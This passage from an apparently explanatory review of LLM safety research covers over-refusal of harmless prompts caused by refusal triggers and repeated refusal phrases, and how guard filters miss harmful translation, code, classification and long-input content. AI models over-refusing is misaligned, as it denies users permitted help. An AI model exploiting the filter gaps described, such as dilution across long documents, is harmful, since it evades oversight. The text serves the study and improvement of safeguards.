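| Harmless prompts that look harmful, refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| SorryBench, answered | 85.7% | 1.36% | 7.95% |

Xue and colleagues attribute the refusals to "refusal triggers", harmless phrases such as "Can you help me" that appear in harmful training prompts. Training a model to refuse those prompts links the harmless phrases to refusal as well. Matched data break this link by pairing the same phrases with an answer. To support their explanation, they report that the activations of harmless prompts the model refused were closer to those of the triggers than the activations of harmless prompts it answered.

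Matching greatly reduced over-refusal but raised the rate of harmful answers by 6.6 points. The model still refused most of the harmless prompts that look harmful, so it had not fully learned to tell them from harmful ones. The researchers also reworded the matched prompts to be progressively less like the harmful ones. Training on the moderately reworded prompts raised the refusal rate on general conversation from 21% to 55% and lowered the SorryBench rate from 8% to 3.5%. A developer can therefore adjust the similarity to reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

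Safety training with general data doesn't always make a model refuse mathematics questions. When the researchers used reinforcement learning with a fixed rule for rewards, the model refused none of them with either set of harmless data. The trade-off remained on other tests. With matched data, the model refused 57% of harmless prompts that look harmful, down from 98%, but the rate of successful attacks on SorryBench rose from 8% to 25%. The researchers scored all these tests by searching for refusal phrases, so a harmless response without such a phrase would count as a successful attack.

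The content of the refusals also affects how well a model learns the distinction. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, divided each refusal into a set phrase, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and the reasons that follow. They fine-tuned base models on 256 safety examples that contained the phrase, the reasons or both, along with 1,024 ordinary examples. The table gives the share of prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered.

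| Content of the refusals | Harmful prompts (two tests) | Harmless prompts that look harmful (two tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase only | 3% and 2% | 48% and 44% |
| Phrase and reasons | 2% and 2% | 39% and 41% |
| Reasons only | 2% and 6% | 71% and 60% |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 4% and 5% | 80% and 72% |

Removing the phrase made the model much more willing to answer harmless questions, such as how to blow up a balloon, with only a small rise in harmful answers. Reasons that named the action worked best, perhaps because they explain what is wrong with the particular request. On four tests of disguised attacks, models trained on reasons alone were about as safe as those trained on both parts.

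Part of the problem comes from repeating the same phrase, rather than from the wording of the refusal. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every set of reasons, the model answered only 44% and 46% of the harmless prompts. They also added a refusal phrase only to responses to prompts containing a particular word. With "shoot", the share of harmless questions about shooting that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, while its answers about drugs and killing hardly changed. Each word had only 50 test questions, but the share answered fell for all five words they tried.

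Xue and colleagues changed the harmless prompts, and Kim and Kim changed the refusals, so a developer could combine the two methods. Neither team tested documents or transformation tasks. Training data for those tasks would need to pair the same text with different instructions, so that a model learns to label a hateful leaflet for a moderator but refuse to make it more persuasive. None of the training sets described above is built around such pairs, and the sets from Jan and colleagues and from Fu, Xiao and colleagues train models to refuse regardless of the instruction.

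Filter developers have adopted a similar form of matching. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model from Astroware AI. The model's training data pair each harmful subcategory with harmless prompts on the same topic, in similar words but with a different intent. Averaged over seven tests, its smallest version wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. These averages alone don't show how much the pairing contributed.

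### Filters and tasks

A filter can cover a gap in a model's training without changing the model, but only if the filter doesn't have the same gap. Jan and colleagues added a filter to each of their three models before any fine-tuning. GPT-4o-mini got OpenAI's moderation tool, Gemini got its own strictest safety setting, and Llama got Meta's Llama Guard. The table gives attack success rates without and with the filter.

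| Model | Code | Translation | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% → 12% | 91.8% → 28.6% | 51.8% → 48.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8% → 6% | 14.3% → 4.1% | 23.2% → 16.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% → 5.9% | 29.4% → 23.5% | 80.4% → 65.5% |

OpenAI's tool stopped most of the translations but none of the code, whereas Llama Guard stopped most of the code but few of the translations. All three filters did poorly on classification. The output is often a single word, which gives a filter little to detect, and many of the inputs were mild stereotypes.

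Training on the missing tasks worked better than combining a filter with text-only safety examples, at least on prompts similar to the training data. For GPT-4o-mini tuned on summarising, the combination lowered the translation rate to 22.4%, while the four-task examples alone lowered it to 4.1%. Jan and colleagues didn't report how many harmless prompts the filters blocked.

### Filters and long inputs

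Guard models also have trouble with long inputs, and some cut off any text past their length limit. The obvious remedy is to split the input into pieces, run the guard on each one, and flag the input if the guard judges any piece harmful. This counters dilution, because a harmful passage makes up a much larger share of a short piece than of a whole file.

In LongGuard, Chen and colleagues tested six guards with the input split into pieces of 128 words. F1 combines the share of harmful inputs that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Splitting raised the average F1 from 40% to 77% for inputs of 32,768 words, but lowered it from 83% to 82% for inputs of 256 words.

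The cost is false alarms, because every piece is another chance for a mistake. If a guard wrongly flags a harmless piece with probability f, and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in N pieces is

1 − (1 − f)^N

A document of 32,768 words splits into 256 pieces of 128 words. The guard would wrongly flag 23% of harmless documents of that length if f were 0.1%, and 92% if f were 1%.

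Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing the size of the pieces according to the input's length and type, and by not splitting when that worked better, but the false alarm rate across all lengths still rose from 17% to 29%. It could be higher on real files, because the harmless text in this test came from Wikipedia and the researchers had removed every passage that any guard in a panel flagged as unsafe. Real contracts, court records and news archives contain many such passages. Splitting still raised F1 when the surrounding text was real chat conversations, source code or Chinese Wikipedia.

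Another method sharpens the guard's attention in the few heads that best pick out harmful passages. This raised overall F1 from 65% to 76%, compared with 82% for splitting, and added little computation. The share of alarms that were correct stayed about the same. However, the method requires access to the guard's internals.

A guard that checks each piece of a text separately can't detect a problem that depends on how distant parts relate. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* tests a guard that compares a numerical summary of an input with stored examples, on the task of detecting answers that their source documents don't support. Even when the researchers removed the guard's 256-token limit and processed the whole input, either in pieces or with a method designed for long texts, the AUC was only 0.46 to 0.56, about the same as chance. They attribute this to the numerical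 summaries being too coarse to capture whether an answer follows from a passage. A stronger guard might do better on the full text. But if it read only 128 words at a time, it would still miss a dangerous procedure whose steps are scattered over three hundred pages and look harmless individually.
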